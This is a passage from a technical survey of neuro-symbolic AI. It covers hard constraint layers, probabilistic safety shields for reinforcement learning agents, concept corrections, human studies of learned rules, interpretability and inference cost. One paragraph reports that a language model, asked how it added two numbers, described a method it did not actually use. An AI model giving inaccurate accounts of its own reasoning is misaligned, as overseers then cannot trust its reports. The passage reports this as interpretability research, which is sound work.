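A rule change fails if the new rule needs a concept that the network never learned. A programmer can't add a rule about digits in red ink to this program, because the network has no output for ink colour. That gap is easy to notice, but a concept with the right name and the wrong meaning is harder. In the coin test, swapping heads and tails does no harm under the original rule. But if a programmer adds a rule that checks whether both coins show heads, a system with the names swapped will answer yes for two tails.

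A new rule takes effect immediately only if the system uses its rules to compute answers, as DeepProbLog does. A Logic Tensor Network has to be retrained first.

### Giving forbidden outputs zero probability

A network that predicts several labels at once can contradict itself, for instance by labelling a photo "cat" but not "animal". A soft constraint adds a penalty for such contradictions to the training loss. A hard constraint makes them impossible. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the last layer of a network with one that computes

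p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here x is the input and y a complete set of labels. The network supplies q, its own probability for y. The factor c is 1 if y obeys the rules and 0 otherwise. Z is the sum of q × c over all possible y, so dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the rule is that every cat is an animal, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "animal" 0.45, independently of each other.

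| Labels | Network alone | Obeys the rule? | With the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, animal | 0.27 | yes | 0.40 |
| cat, not an animal | 0.33 | no | 0 |
| not a cat, animal | 0.18 | yes | 0.27 |
| neither | 0.22 | yes | 0.33 |

The network's most probable answer is the impossible one. The layer removes it and divides the probabilities of the other answers by Z = 0.67, so the answer becomes "cat, animal".

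The Semantic Loss, a common soft alternative, converts the same 0.67 into a penalty of −log 0.67, or about 0.40, which training can reduce by making the impossible answer less probable. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) points out that this penalty, unlike those based on fuzzy logic, does not depend on how the rule is written. But it applies only during training, so the finished network can still break the rule.

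Ahmed and colleagues compared the two on route finding. In one task the network had to find the shortest path through a small grid with missing connections, and in the other the route that was easiest to travel across a map from the computer game Warcraft II. An answer was valid if it formed an unbroken path, and correct if it matched the best path exactly.

| Method | Grid, valid | Grid, correct | Map, valid | Map, correct |
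|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary output layer | 7.0% | 5.6% | 56.9% | 55.0% |
| Semantic Loss | 75.2% | 28.5% | 61.2% | 59.4% |
| Semantic Loss with an entropy term | 91.6% | 30.1% | – | – |
| semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 37.6% | 100% | 78.2% |

With the soft penalty, a quarter of the answers on the grid and more than a third on the map still broke the rules. The layer broke none and found more of the correct paths, but 62% of its paths on the grid were still wrong. The gap between valid and correct answers was wider in a task that involved predicting gene functions from hundreds of nested labels. On one data set, every prediction obeyed the hierarchy, but only 3.8% were completely correct.

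The rule about cats does not specify which label the layer should drop. If the photo shows a toy cat, the correct answer is "neither", and the layer will turn a contradictory answer into one that is consistent but still wrong.

### Shields for agents that act

Agents often learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Such an agent has a policy, which gives each possible action a probability in the current situation. A shield is a filter between the policy and the action. Older shields reject every action that their rules class as unsafe, which requires a definite yes or no about each danger. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use the probabilities instead:

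π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

The original policy π assigns a probability to each action a in situation s, and π⁺ is the shielded policy. A ProbLog program computes P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in situation s. The denominator is the average of this probability over all actions, weighted by their probabilities under π.

In their example, a network gives a probability of 0.8 that an obstacle is in front of a car, and a rule states that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. To keep the calculation short, the table treats the other actions as completely safe.

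| Action | Original policy | Probability of being safe | Product | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| steer right | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| steer left | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| brake | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The products add up to 0.64, the probability that the original policy acts safely. The shielded policy raises this to 0.84. The car still accelerates 22% of the time, so this kind of shield reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. An older shield would round the 0.8 up to 1 and block acceleration. But it would also round a probability of 0.4 down to 0 and let the car accelerate as if the road were clear.

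Yang and colleagues counted safety violations during training in three simple games where an agent had to avoid fires, ghosts or the grass beside a race track. They trained the agent with both the shield and a soft penalty for unsafe policies.

| Sensors | Fewer violations than with no shield | Fewer than with a rejecting shield |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 50.2% | 25.7% |
| neural, over 99% accurate | 51.3% | 24.5% |

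About half of the violations remained even when the agent had perfect sensors. On the race track, the sensors detected grass near the car but did not measure how fast the car was sliding towards it. The rejecting shield relied on them completely and caused 18% more violations there than using no shield.

The shield also checked only one step ahead. In the game with ghosts, rules that covered three steps lowered the violation score from 0.82 to 0.57, but the size of the compiled circuit grew from 116 to 8,246. With four steps it reached 373,676. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this growth by estimating the safety of whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next crossing. If each of a manoeuvre's ten steps is safe with probability 0.99, the whole manoeuvre is safe with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The agent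 cannot calculate this probability in advance because the world's responses are unknown, so a second network learns to estimate it from experience.

Ascari and colleagues tested the method on a street map where the agent sometimes slid in its previous direction. The method led to 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield when the network learned its estimates along with the policy, and 98% fewer when it learned them beforehand.

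### A correct rule and a misread pedestrian

These results depend on the symbols being right. Ascari and colleagues assume that their rules are correct and their sensors are noise-free. Under one of their rules, a move is unsafe if a pedestrian is in the next cell. If the sensor misses the pedestrian, the program assigns the move a safety probability of 1, and the shield allows it.

In the car example, suppose there is an obstacle, but the network gives it a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.8. Accelerating then appears safe with probability 0.991, and the shielded policy still accelerates with probability 0.498. The car will crash about 45% of the time, since accelerating towards a real obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. The shielded policy is provably at least as safe as the original in every situation, but the proof uses the program's own probabilities of safety.

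Hard constraints have the same limit, since the output "no pedestrian, drive on" satisfies the rule even if the network has missed a pedestrian. Mättas and colleagues list the scope of guarantees as one of the field's recurring trade-offs.

### Correcting a concept

If the network misreads an image, a person may be able to correct the mistake by hand. Koh and colleagues introduced such interventions for concept bottleneck models in 2020. Using knee x-rays and bird photographs, they found that replacing predicted concept values with the true ones improved the final predictions. Most later studies have simulated the person. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, a program overwrites randomly chosen groups of concepts with their labels, and accuracy rises with each group.

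A simulation with true labels measures what a person who never errs could achieve. *Measuring What Matters* also simulates less reliable people, and compares the corrected models with an end-to-end network at sorting pictures of fictional robots into two types by physical features such as foot shape. The end-to-end network gets 88% right. The table shows the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model with different sets of concepts. The simulated expert in the last column is right about each concept 80% of the time.

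| Concepts in the model | No corrections | One concept, true value | All concepts, true values | All concepts, by the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| those that determine the type | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| those visible in a limited sample | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| the same, labelled by an AI model | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% | 52.3% |
| chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% | 55.4% |

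With the right concepts, setting just one to its true value makes the model more accurate than the end-to-end network. The expert also achieves this when allowed to correct only one concept, reaching 88.6% accuracy. When the expert goes through all the concepts, accuracy falls to 86.0%, because the expert also replaces some correct values with wrong ones.

The second row shows the effect of a missing concept. The sample contained only six of the ten types of foot, and the model had a separate concept for each of the six. For a robot with an unfamiliar foot, all six concepts are false, and no correction can indicate whether the foot is pointed or flat. After all corrections were made, the model was right for 77% of these robots and 92% of the others.

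In the last two rows, replacing predicted concepts with their true values makes the model less accurate. Its final stage relied on concept leakage, which a correction erases. To confirm this, the researchers rounded the model's own concept predictions to yes or no. Rounding changed none of its answers about concepts, but its task accuracy fell by a similar amount.

The benefit of corrections also depends on which concepts the helper gets wrong. A language model and the simulated expert each identified 80% of the concepts correctly overall, but the language model's corrections achieved only 11% of the possible gain, compared with 42% for the expert's. The language model could only guess whether a robot had knees, and this was the concept that most often needed correcting.

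A sensible-looking constraint can remove most of the benefit of correcting concepts. The researchers required that knees never count against one of the two types. The true rule gives knees a negative weight, so the constraint set the weight to zero and the model ignored knees. Its training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, which most engineers would accept. But correcting every concept now gained only one or two percentage points, compared with about eight before.

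Named concepts can also help a person find the source of an error. In an example from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model labelled a photograph "barbershop" because it had wrongly detected a barbershop sign. Setting that concept's influence on the answer to zero corrected the label.

Some designs include a bypass, which gives the final stage information beyond the named concepts to make it more accurate. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) finds that models which rely less on bypasses respond more strongly to corrections, so right corrections help them more and wrong ones harm them more. However, in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model with a bypass still responded to corrections on every data set tested. Models that learn their concepts without labels are harder to correct. *Chat-CBM* (2025) describes direct intervention on them as nearly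 infeasible and has a language model edit the concepts instead.

### What happens when real people make the corrections

Bogani, Debole and colleagues tested the method with 705 people in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). In the first of two studies, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, with help from a model that was right about 80% of them. The model's six concepts included time pressure and a request to reply.

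| Help from the model | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 76% |
| its answer | 81% |
| its answer and concepts | 83% |
| its answer and concepts, with the option to change them | 83% |

Participants mostly changed concepts that the model had got wrong, as its designers intend. But being able to change the concepts helped no more than just seeing them, and the differences between the three kinds of help were not significant. On emails that the model misjudged, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

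The second study used two similar species of sparrow, whose markings are easier to agree on than the tone of an email. From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models improve joint accuracy only if people find the task difficult, can easily recognise the concepts and actively use the controls. People also use the controls for purposes other than correcting errors. In the expert study in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), only about half of the interventions corrected an error.

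### Revising the model through its explanations

Correcting a concept fixes one answer, and the model may repeat the mistake on the next image. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) describes a way to make corrections last. The user marks the parts of the model's explanation that should not have mattered, and the model is then retrained with a penalty for explanations that conflict with those marks.

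One data set has a misleading cue built in. Images of the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and in all the training images the large cube is grey. A network can therefore learn to rely on grey to identify the class. In the test images the cube has a random colour, so a network that relies on grey does badly.

The neuro-symbolic model first turns an image into a table of objects with their shape, size, material and colour. A second network classifies the image from this table, and a standard method estimates how much each entry contributed. Feedback can therefore refer to a specific attribute, such as the cube's colour. Explanations of the convolutional network's classifications only highlight regions of the image, so feedback can direct it to the cube, which it already used, but not to ignore the cube's colour.

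| Data set | Model | Test accuracy before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| three classes | convolutional network | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| three classes | neuro-symbolic model | 81.7% | 91.3% |
| seven classes | convolutional network | 84.5% | 89.3% |
| seven classes | neuro-symbolic model | 91.0% | 95.0% |

On three classes, feedback raised the neuro-symbolic model's score by almost ten points and the convolutional network's by half a point. On seven classes the gains were similar, at four and almost five points respectively, so feedback on regions can work too. The neuro-symbolic model also had an advantage because its first stage had already been trained on labelled objects. The feedback came from a program rather than real users, and it gave the true class rules, which is more than a user who had only noticed the trap would know.

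In another test, closer to what such a user might do, the only feedback was a general rule that grey should never matter. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but average accuracy over the three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes are equally large, this implies that accuracy on the other two fell from about 96% to 83%. Results varied a good deal between runs, but this one readable rule seems to have had a large side effect that a user could not have predicted from its wording.

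### Changing an end-to-end network

Engineers can change an end-to-end network by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. With a language model, they can also reword the prompt, edit the parameters that seem to store a fact, or steer its activations, the internal values it computes as it runs. An edit may change a fact in one direction but not the other, as with the reversal curse described earlier.

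*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with correcting named concepts. Two models had to recognise medical emergencies in 400 short case descriptions, of which 144 described a real hazard. The models were Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, and Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. Both missed more than half of the hazards.

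A simple classifier that used Qwen's activations could rank a hazard above a harmless case 98.2% of the time, so the model's problem was not a lack of information. Basu and colleagues then tried to use the information in the activations to improve Qwen's answers.

| Model | Change | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling | concepts linked to hazards | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
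| Steerling | randomly chosen concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen | features found by a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen | shifting activations at one layer | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen | strong steering towards correct detections | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

A sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but setting the top 20 to the levels typical of correct detections changed no outcome. Only strong steering had a net benefit, with 15 more hazards detected, and it left three quarters of the errors uncorrected. The table covers only real hazards, so it does not show how many harmless cases the steering turned into false alarms.

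The concept model did worst. Changing the relevant concepts had about the same effect as changing random ones, and switching the hazard concepts off worked best, which is the opposite of what a doctor would try. The models differ in much more than their concepts, so this isn't a clean comparison of two kinds of control. Both models are also small, and larger ones may respond differently.

Steerling's result shows that naming a concept is not enough to predict the effect of changing it. A person can set one of Steerling's concepts to any value, but has to run the model to find out what happens, because another learned network connects the concepts to the answer. In the program for the self-driving car, anyone can calculate the effect of changing `red_light` beforehand, because the rule that connects it to stopping is written down.

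None of these studies compares changing a rule in a logic program with fine-tuning, prompting or editing an end-to-end network on the same task. Manhaeve and colleagues did not try to adapt a network trained on single-digit sums to two-digit ones, and *Measuring What Matters* applies corrections to its concept models but not to its end-to-end network. Stammer and colleagues revised both of their models, but their neuro-symbolic model uses a learned network in place of a logic program's rules. A direct test could start with two equally accurate systems, make the same change to the behaviour of each, and count the examples and hours of work each change takes and the previously correct answers that become wrong.

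## Are these systems easier to understand than end-to-end networks?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. DeepProbLog's figure of 96% for the reading "0 then 1" is faithful at the level of the rules and concepts, because it comes from the circuit that computed the answer. Explanations of end-to-end networks usually describe the network from outside. For example, a saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affect the output. It can show that a region mattered, but not what the network detected there or how that affected the output.

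### Do the rules compute the answer?

The argument from faithfulness applies only to systems that compute their answers from rules. *Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reviews 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks and sorts them by the stage at which they introduce symbols.

| Role of the symbols | Studies | Example | Faithfulness of an explanation by rules |
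|---|---|---|---|
| describing a network after training | 79 | a decision tree that imitates a classifier | depends on how well the tree imitates the network |
| guiding the training | 71 | a penalty for breaking a rule | depends on whether the network obeys the rule |
| taking part in the computation | 123 | a program that reasons over a network's outputs | exact for the reasoning stage |

A readable rule, like a saliency map, can thus be an outside description of the network rather than part of its computation. Suppose a decision tree agrees with a network on 95% of 10,000 loan applications. The tree is wrong about the network's other 500 decisions, and even where the two agree, the network may have reached its decision differently. Stan and colleagues add that small sets of extracted rules miss unusual cases, while large sets become unreadable.

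Logic Tensor Networks are counted among the systems that compute with symbols, but a trained one classifies inputs without using its rules. A user therefore has to check separately whether its outputs satisfy them.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The best evidence that readable concepts can reveal a hidden fault comes from a video game. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that choose their moves in three steps:

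1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size.
2. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
3. A decision tree compares these relations with thresholds and selects a move.

The researchers train a small neural network and then convert it into the tree. The finished agent uses the tree to play, so the path through the tree is a faithful account of each choice.

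In Pong, a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The agents scored 17.2 on average, higher than agents using an ordinary convolutional network (16.4) and a human player (14.6). But the tree's path for one move compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position. Delfosse and colleagues found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a short delay, with a 99.6% correlation between their heights, so an agent could play well by watching the opponent.

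To test this, they made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play. Saliency maps had not revealed this problem in the convolutional agents, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. The concept-based agents were easy to fix, because training them without the opponent in their list of objects let them play well whether or not it was visible.

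Researchers can run the invisible-opponent test on any agent, even one without named concepts. Here, the named concepts helped the researchers choose which of many possible tests to try. The concepts were also unusually reliable, because the object extractor read the positions almost perfectly from the game's memory. If the agent had learned to recognise objects from pixels, its `ball` output might have responded to something else, and its decision path would then have misled the researchers.

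### Where the explanation stops

In most neuro-symbolic systems, a network has to supply the concepts that the rules use, and a faithful account of the rules doesn't explain how the network produced them. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, consider this limit decisive. They graded 191 studies on whether people can read what passes between the network and the logic and whether they can follow the decision. They graded 74 studies low, 110 medium-low, three medium, one medium-high and three high.

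These grades are strict. An earlier system by Marconato and colleagues, which uses explicit rules to derive answers from concepts such as colours and digits, received the lowest grade because a network supplies the concepts. The three systems with the highest grade are all logical neural networks, in which each neuron corresponds to a part of a formula. Two of them start from facts in a knowledge base, so they avoid the hardest part of the problem, which is interpreting images. The reviewers also based the grades on their reading of each design and did not test what users understood. Still, the grades contradict the common assumption that adding logic to a network makes the whole system transparent.

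*Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) warns that complex interactions between the neural and symbolic parts make the opacity worse, and proposes explaining such systems backwards from the decision. Suppose the self-driving car stops because its network detects a red light and no pedestrian. The red light alone requires a stop, so an engineer who wants to explain the network's role in the decision only has to explain the `red_light` output, and can ignore the outputs for pedestrians and green lights. This reduces the work, but the engineer still has to explain how a neural network produced that output.

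The reasoning stage can also be too large to read. A program for adding two numbers needs only a few rules, however long the numbers are. But a sum of 9 has ten possible readings if each number has one digit, and a sum of 9,999 has 10,000 if each has four digits, all of which contribute to the probability of the answer. A user can look at the few most probable readings, but this shows only part of the calculation, and the omitted part matters most when the network is unsure. The shield in the game with ghosts had a similar problem, since its circuit grew enormously as its rules covered more future steps.

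In Lipton's terms, such a system is decomposable but not simulatable. Stan and colleagues similarly argue that symbolic form alone does not guarantee that people can understand an explanation. Whether they can depends on the number of predicates, the length of the rules, the names and the layout.

### Do learned rules help people?

Only testing people can show how much they understand. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) restates a standard that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A weak learner improves its predictions by learning from data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner can also teach what it has learned to people, who then do better than people who studied only the data.

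*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported the first experiment to meet Michie's highest standard. It used inductive logic programming, which learns logic programs from examples, and an invented chemistry in which the rules for "exothermic" have the same structure as those for "grandparent". The participants were 43 students who knew Prolog. Of the 22 who first tried to find the rules from examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven. After seeing the four rules the computer had learned, they averaged 5.24 on equivalent questions, an increase of about 1.7 standard deviations.

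Practice may account for part of that gain, because these students took two similar tests. But the rules themselves helped. The remaining 21 participants saw them before their only test and averaged 4.33, about 1.1 standard deviations above the first group's score without the rules.

In another experiment, the researchers gave 78 students short programs about family relations and hid the name of the relation. They asked seven questions about each program and also asked what the relation was.

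| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their average score | Average score of students who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

The program for "ancestor" builds chains in the same way as `is_bigger` in the animal example. The program is short, and all of the students had passed a course in Prolog, but fewer than half recognised the relation. Students who recognised a relation answered more questions correctly, but Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that being able to answer the questions may instead have helped them find the name.

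Shortening a program didn't reliably help either. Defining "great-grandparent" directly from "father" and "mother" takes eight rules, but only three with an extra predicate for "parent". The extra predicate made a difference only in the hardest version of the task, where the students saw no familiar names and had not yet thought about the relation's meaning. Even there, the effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

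### When explanations do harm

Explanations can also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, had a computer learn rules for winning noughts and crosses. They then disguised the game as a contest for territory so that participants would not recognise it. Players win by capturing three territories on the same island or three with the same resource. A pair is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free.

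The main comparison involved 58 online participants who had average scores on an initial test. Half practised and saw only which moves were right. The others also received explanations in words and pictures, based on the learned rules.

| Position | Learned rule in plain words | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| win in one move | Complete a set of three. | no clear effect |
| win in two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent with none. | better play (p = 0.028) |
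| win in three moves | Make one pair. After the opponent blocks it, you can win in two moves. | worse play (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. An explanation is useless if applying it takes as much effort as solving the problem directly, as when a player can win in one move. It does harm if its rules are too complex to learn, because people then remember only part of the strategy.

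They measure complexity by the number of different programs of the same size that a learner would have to consider. With m rule shapes, p predicates, at most j conditions in a rule and n rules, this is

number of programs = mⁿ × p^((1 + j) × n)

In the game, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each additional rule multiplies the number of possible programs by 4 × 2³ = 32. There are 1,024 possible programs with two rules, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven. The strategy for winning in three moves has seven rules. Ai and colleagues estimated from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that the online participants could handle two rules and a group of students could handle four.

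This explanation fits the results, but the estimates come from the same experiments, so the results don't test them independently. The student group was also too small to confirm the effect, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, which Ai and colleagues attribute partly to familiarity with the game. Teaching a strategy in stages could help, but *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) cautions that teaching might hinder people learning complex tasks and lead them to more laborious strategies.

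### Expert explanations and machine-written ones

In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could turn learned programs into good explanations. The programs chose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. If there are eight equally likely faults, a test that separates four from the other four provides 1 bit of information, and one that separates a single fault from the other seven provides 0.54 bits. The researchers scored people's choices of test on this scale.

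The analysis covered 144 participants. Forty practised with feedback alone, 62 also read explanations by language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts. All then solved 15 problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly in any domain (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

Among the 56 participants who had done best on their first problem, those with expert explanations outperformed those without explanations on circuits by 1.08 standard deviations. The language models' explanations gave no advantage. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so a further study needs to confirm the result.

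The experts concentrated on the central rule, while the language models wrote longer and more elaborate texts. Three language models served as judges, and two of them had also written explanations for the study. The judges nevertheless rated such elaborate texts above the short templates that had helped people in earlier studies. Their ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a test with people.

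### What the human studies leave out

In all these experiments, people learned rules about things that already had names. No neural network had to recognise a substance or a territory, so the results concern only the reasoning half of a neuro-symbolic system. The comparison group received no explanation, so the experiments did not compare the rules with explanations of an end-to-end network. Bogani and colleagues' study of fraudulent emails did include a network's concepts, but seeing them made no significant difference.

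*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments that tested post-hoc explanations on 1,150 people, who tried to predict an image classifier's decisions. Some saw explanations while they learned how the classifier behaved, some saw none, and a control group saw maps that carried no information about the classifier. Seeing the uninformative maps made people worse at predicting the decisions than seeing no explanation. A logic program with misnamed concepts might have the same effect, since its explanations would also look informative, but none of these studies tested that.

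Researchers could use the same task for a direct comparison. They could train a neuro-symbolic system and an end-to-end network to equal accuracy, give people the best available explanations of each, and count how many of each system's new decisions people predict correctly. Such evidence is rare. Stan and colleagues found few studies with human participants in the literature they reviewed, and recommend them for high-stakes uses. Mättas and colleagues drew 313 entries from 152 papers for their survey and tagged each as measured, formal, claimed or not evaluated, which at least separates demonstrated benefits from asserted ones.

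### Reading an end-to-end network from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability is now a stronger alternative than saliency maps. Researchers in this field try to identify what a trained network's internal values represent and how they combine to produce an output. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, which separates those values into features. People or language models then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

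This method can find concepts that no designer thought to include. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examined features learned from bird photographs, and the most active included features for leafless branches and bodies of water. A designer would be more likely to list beak shapes and wing colours. If a network recognised seabirds by the water behind them, a feature for water could reveal this, while a named concept such as `seabird` would seem correct.

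However, interpreting the features takes time. The study's 21 participants looked at five images for each of the two features, worked out what the feature represented and estimated how strongly it would respond. They took an average of 25 minutes for both features together. At that rate, one person would need about 770 hours to do the same for the 3,695 hazard-related features that Basu and colleagues found in a small language model.

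End-to-end networks can also be explained with logical formulas for single neurons, such as one stating that a neuron responds to water or sky but not to boats. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), 100 people rated such formulas for 60 neurons. The paper lists the complexity of the formulas as a limitation, so these explanations can become unreadable, as large logic programs can. The raters judged whether the concepts seemed to fit, which is easier than predicting what the network will do.

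Finding a feature doesn't show how the network uses it. Circuit tracing addresses this by replacing parts of a language model with a more readable approximation and following how the approximation's features activate one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied it to the model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features for Texas between the question and the answer, "Austin". Replacing these with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", which confirmed that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

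They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the approximate size of the sum, while another works out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5. Together the paths give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Only the internal analysis showed that this explanation was unfaithful.

Such successes are still partial. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their method traces circuits in an approximation of the model, which can differ from the original, and it doesn't explain how the model decides which earlier words to attend to. Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed in practical tests, including the medical one by Basu and colleagues. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues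 at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal values. A simple classifier using all these values did almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of data. Classifiers built on a few autoencoder features did worse on the unfamiliar data.

Researchers could also use these tools on the network inside a logic program, since the program's rules don't explain how the network gets from pixels to digits. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives a reason to expect better results there, because a network that only has to recognise digits or traffic lights has a narrower task than one that must produce the final answer.

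## What does the declarative interface cost, and does it work with large language models?

A classifier produces an answer with one pass through its network. DeepProbLog also has to work out which combinations of the network's outputs would make a query true, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. People also have to write the rules and choose the concepts. Large language models could do some of this work, since they can write rules and already recognise many concepts.

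### Why exact inference is slow

DeepProbLog defines the probability of a query as a sum over the possible worlds in which the query is true. If a program has n yes-or-no facts, each with a probability of 0.5, its 2ⁿ worlds are equally probable, and the probability of a query is the fraction of worlds in which it is true. For example, if a burglary and an earthquake each had a probability of 0.5, the alarm would go off in three of the four worlds, so its probability would be 0.75. Multiplying 0.75 by 2² gives 3, the number of worlds in which the alarm goes off. A method that computes these probabilities exactly can therefore also count solutions.

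Counting solutions is an instance of weighted model counting, which is #P-hard (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025, *DeepProofLog*). This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

Addition is an example of how quickly the number of cases grows. The last column gives the number of readings that add up to a number made only of nines, such as 99.

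| Digits in each number | Images | Possible readings | Readings that give 9…9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 8 | 100 million | 10,000 |
| 15 | 30 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ |

A program can avoid much of this work if the problem splits into parts. Take two-digit numbers whose sum is 63. The units add up to 3 in four ways or to 13 in six ways. In the first case the tens must add up to 6, which they can do in seven ways. In the second case there is a carry, so the tens must add up to 5, in six ways. That makes 4 × 7 + 6 × 6 = 64 readings, but the program does not have to list them. It can handle each column separately:

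P(sum is 63) = P(units make 3) × P(tens make 6) + P(units make 13) × P(tens make 5)

The four probabilities on the right cover only 4 + 7 + 6 + 6 = 23 pairs of digits. Each extra column adds at most 20 pairs but multiplies the number of readings by about ten. The shortcut works because a column affects the next one only through the carry, so it does not work for rules that link every concept to every other.

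Manhaeve and colleagues measured how DeepProbLog divides its time. These are averages per example:

| Task | Instantiating and compiling the rules | Running the network and the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| single-digit sums (smallest task) | 0.01 s | 0.002 s |
| poker game (largest program) | 1.3 s | 0.05 s |

Preparing the circuit took five times as long as using it in the smallest task and 26 times as long in the largest. Storing and reusing circuits saves time. Single-digit addition needs only 19, which take about 0.2 seconds in total to prepare, while preparing a new one for each of 30,000 examples would take five minutes. But sums of two four-digit numbers have 19,999 possible values, and each needs its own circuit.

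*Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic Landscape*, by Fenske, Romero Schellhorn and colleagues, also describes a general trade-off in the choice of language, in which a richer logic can express more but takes more computation to reason over. Most systems avoid this by instantiating the rules, which typically turns a few short rules into a large formula.

### Faster inference and what it gives up

Some remedies speed up the exact calculation, and others approximate it. Jiao and colleagues compared several on sums of two long handwritten numbers. The table shows the share of correct sums, with the training time in minutes in brackets. A dash means training did not finish within 24 hours.

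| System | Inference | 4 digits | 15 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLay | exact | – | – | – |
| DeepStochLog | exact | 92.7% (141) | – | – |
| DeepSoftLog | exact | 93.5% (880) | 77.1% (1,325) | – |
| DeepProofLog, exact version | exact | 94.0% (25) | 80.8% (42) | 37.8% (106) |
| Scallop | approximate | 92.3% (74) | – | – |
| A-NeSI | approximate | 92.6% (70) | 75.9% (917) | – |
| EXAL | approximate | 91.8% (32) | 73.3% (145) | – |
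| DeepProofLog, sampled version | approximate | 93.5% (26) | 76.9% (50) | 0.0% (283) |

KLay evaluates arithmetic circuits on graphics processors, which calculate many nodes at once. The result stays exact and users can still follow every branch, but the circuit does not get smaller.

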